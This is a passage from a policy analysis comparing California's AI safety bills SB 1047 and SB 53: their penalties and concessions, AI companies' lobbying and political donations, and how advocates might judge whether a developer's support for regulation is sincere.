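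| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
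| Changes to coverage | A state agency could change the computing threshold | Only the legislature can change it, with yearly advice |

Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, then broke the law in a way that led to a death. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, on top of damages. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. A developer that saved $5 million by skipping a test it had promised to run would still be $4 million ahead after paying the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity might cost it more, and victims could still sue under ordinary law.

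SB 53 also lets each developer decide what its safety framework contains. The state can fine a company that promised to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons and then failed to test one, but it can't fine a company that never promised the test. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising less, although journalists and rivals can now compare what each company has published.

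The largest developers mostly opposed SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, arguing that the costs would hurt start-ups and discourage companies from releasing their models openly. Wiener replied that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on adapting one, which left out most start-ups (Ghaffary, 2024). The objection about open models was stronger. Under the bill, a company that released a model for anyone to modify would remain responsible for most modified copies unless somebody had spent more than $10 million on retraining them. Meta released its models this way, so it had a reason to object that did not depend on keeping rivals out.

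The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees. Anthropic first asked for changes. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that legislators, with Anthropic's input, replaced a planned new regulator with a board inside an existing agency. Anthropic had also wanted the state to wait for harm before seeking penalties, and the final text allowed penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

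In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He asked three experts to propose something better, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

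SB 53 began as a narrower bill than SB 1047, and its supporters narrowed it further to satisfy opponents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions. Supporters dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the governor's experts had stressed outside evaluation. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who reports a danger has less protection than an employee. Finally, they barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from these models.

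The concessions partly won over some opponents. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. A year later, the Chamber and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for amending his 2025 bill and said they would drop their opposition if he made more changes. Anthropic supported the 2025 bill, as did labour unions, children's groups and many safety organisations. Google, Meta and OpenAI did not register a position of their own.

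Anthropic's support does not explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, because the company supported both bills. The state Senate had also passed both almost unanimously, SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0. The text changed, and so did the opinion of the governor, who had helped to shape the new approach. Anthropic's support may still have made it harder to call the law unworkable. But its letter praised a text that no longer contained the audits and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", so advocates who wanted the audits could not count on their largest corporate ally to fight for them.

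The trade groups also complained that SB 53 exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm could build a powerful model. Large companies would make this argument if they wanted to burden start-ups, but so would opponents who wanted every start-up in California to fight the bill. The argument has some merit, since Newsom's experts had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss important developers.

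### How the companies' positions changed

Within 15 months, OpenAI's Sam Altman went from calling regulation essential to opposing a modest safety bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this reversal typical. It says companies insisted in 2023 that they wanted regulation, then abandoned the idea as political power moved towards deregulation.

OpenAI could reply that wanting one federal system is consistent with opposing a state bill. But the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place, and Altman's complaint to Senator Cruz helped the case for it. OpenAI had earlier supported federal licensing. By July 2026, it and its allies were lobbying for light federal rules centred on transparency, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which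 summarises a Bloomberg report.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from hesitant support for SB 1047 to firm support for SB 53 and then to election campaigns. Besides the company's own $40 million for Public First Action, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). InternetUA reports that Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million in total to support candidates who want mandatory testing and audits, neither of which is in SB 53. Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans, which few safety groups could have afforded on their own (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

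Musk's record shows that support for one AI bill is weak evidence of support for another. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, but his company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act in 2026. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks and Colorado's act with discrimination, so he may have been consistent by his own standards. But an advocate who wanted both kinds of law could have relied on him for only one.

Companies are also divided internally. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations favoured the same side as Anthropic's. Employees don't control their company's lobbying, but they can resign, testify and report violations. Advocates who want allies inside a developer may gain more by supporting whistleblower protection than by working with the company's public affairs office.

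Taking money from a developer also carries risks. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI's leaders and investors, as members of a very small group with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. The election results suggest that Anthropic's money didn't buy much direct influence over Congress, but it could influence the safety movement. A group that gets most of its budget from one developer will find it hard to campaign against that developer's view of audits, even if the developer never asks it to keep quiet. Anthropic could also stop giving before the next election, as investors on the other side have already done. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, just before the vote.

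The association also helps opponents of regulation. Leading the Future's backers say that safety rules protect established developers from competition, and a large gift from one of those developers makes the accusation more believable, whatever the rules contain.

### Can safety work replace oversight?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that AI safety techniques can help companies reduce the burden of a law, either by avoiding it or by changing it. The paper borrows this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing programs were designed around copyright law. For example, a company can offer legislators model testing in place of binding rules.

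Developers publish voluntary frameworks that promise stronger precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Yew and Judge argue that developers describe these tests as rigorous science while also saying that the science is too young for strict legislation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent", and Amodei wrote during the fight over SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their account, companies then pay for more research, which makes the frameworks more credible but doesn't change the conclusion that it is too early for law. Yew and Judge compare this with the banks that paid credit rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2007 financial crisis, since a tester who depends on a developer has a reason not to find too many problems.

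They say that the techniques may work and that their argument is about the techniques' political effects, whatever anyone intended. This makes the argument hard to refute, because any safety research by a company could count as a way to delay regulation. They also don't measure whether testing has displaced a law. Testing is immature, so a developer that says so may be both correct and self-interested.

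SB 53 partly supports their account. The law kept the approach companies had already chosen, in which each developer writes its own framework, but it turned a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce. Claims that the science was too young did not prevent this, although they may have helped keep audits and prescribed tests out of the law. SB 1047's audits would still have been partly open to the comparison with rating agencies, because developers would have hired their own auditors. The bill tried to address this by letting the state set auditing rules and fine auditors for misconduct.

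AI Now goes further, arguing that fears of catastrophe have drawn attention from present harms such as discrimination and brought governments closer to the companies. It points out that the American and British safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with industry. It also attacks SB 813, a California proposal to let developers use a safety certificate as a shield against lawsuits, which is much like the exchange Ball recommends. The evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced other laws is weaker, because states that acted on catastrophic risk also acted on other subjects, as California did with its training-data law.

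For similar reasons, Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* treats weak regulation as no better than none, and calls for testing before release and stronger antitrust enforcement. A weak law can do harm if legislators decide that the problem is solved, and other states have copied California's compromises. But passing a weak law hasn't ended the argument so far. The federal draft of June 2026 would have required two independent audits a year, and California's SB 53 requires the state to publish an annual summary of incidents from 2027. If those summaries reveal serious failures, supporters of stricter rules will have evidence they lacked in 2024.

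### Telling a sincere ally from a strategic one

A developer's support for a rule that costs it little is weak evidence that it is a sincere ally, because a strategic ally would behave the same way. A strategic ally would support rules only while it gained from them, whereas a sincere one would support a rule that reduced the danger even if the rule cost it money.

Suppose that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. A sincere developer would support SB 53 with 90 percent probability. A strategic one that already published a safety framework might do so with 70 percent probability, because the law would cost it little and might burden its rivals. After the developer endorses the bill, the chance that it is sincere is

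0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56 percent,

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose that a second bill requires audits and large penalties, and that 60 percent of sincere developers would support it but only 10 percent of strategic ones. An endorsement would raise the chance to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. By this standard, Anthropic's money for candidates who want audits is better evidence than its letter about SB 53, and its qualified support for SB 1047 falls somewhere between. Support for a specific bill with audits and heavy fines would be better evidence than either, because a candidate's general promise may never turn into a law.

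Advocates could also ask a developer what would change its mind. A company that says testing is too immature for binding rules should be able to say what would make it mature enough, such as two laboratories reaching the same result on the same model. If testing meets that condition and the company finds another reason to wait, the first reason was probably not the real one. A developer's private conduct matters as well as its public statements. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for regulation, a year after it had privately told European officials that its own model was not high-risk.

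An ally can be useful without being sincere. DuPont supported stricter limits on CFCs while it had substitutes to sell, and its support lasted long enough for CFC production to end. AI developers have no similar substitute for powerful models. A developer might profit from a reputation for safety, but it would lose sales if a rule kept its best model off the market, just as Philip Morris lost a customer whenever a smoker quit. Advocates should therefore expect even a friendly developer to resist such a rule, and should try to get the power to stop a release into law while the lost sales still seem remote.

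Developers' support for California's SB 53 will soon face a less public test. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendation on the law's definitions, and it must consider comments from industry. A developer that endorsed the law in public could use those comments, which few voters will read, to ask for a wider definition or a narrower one.
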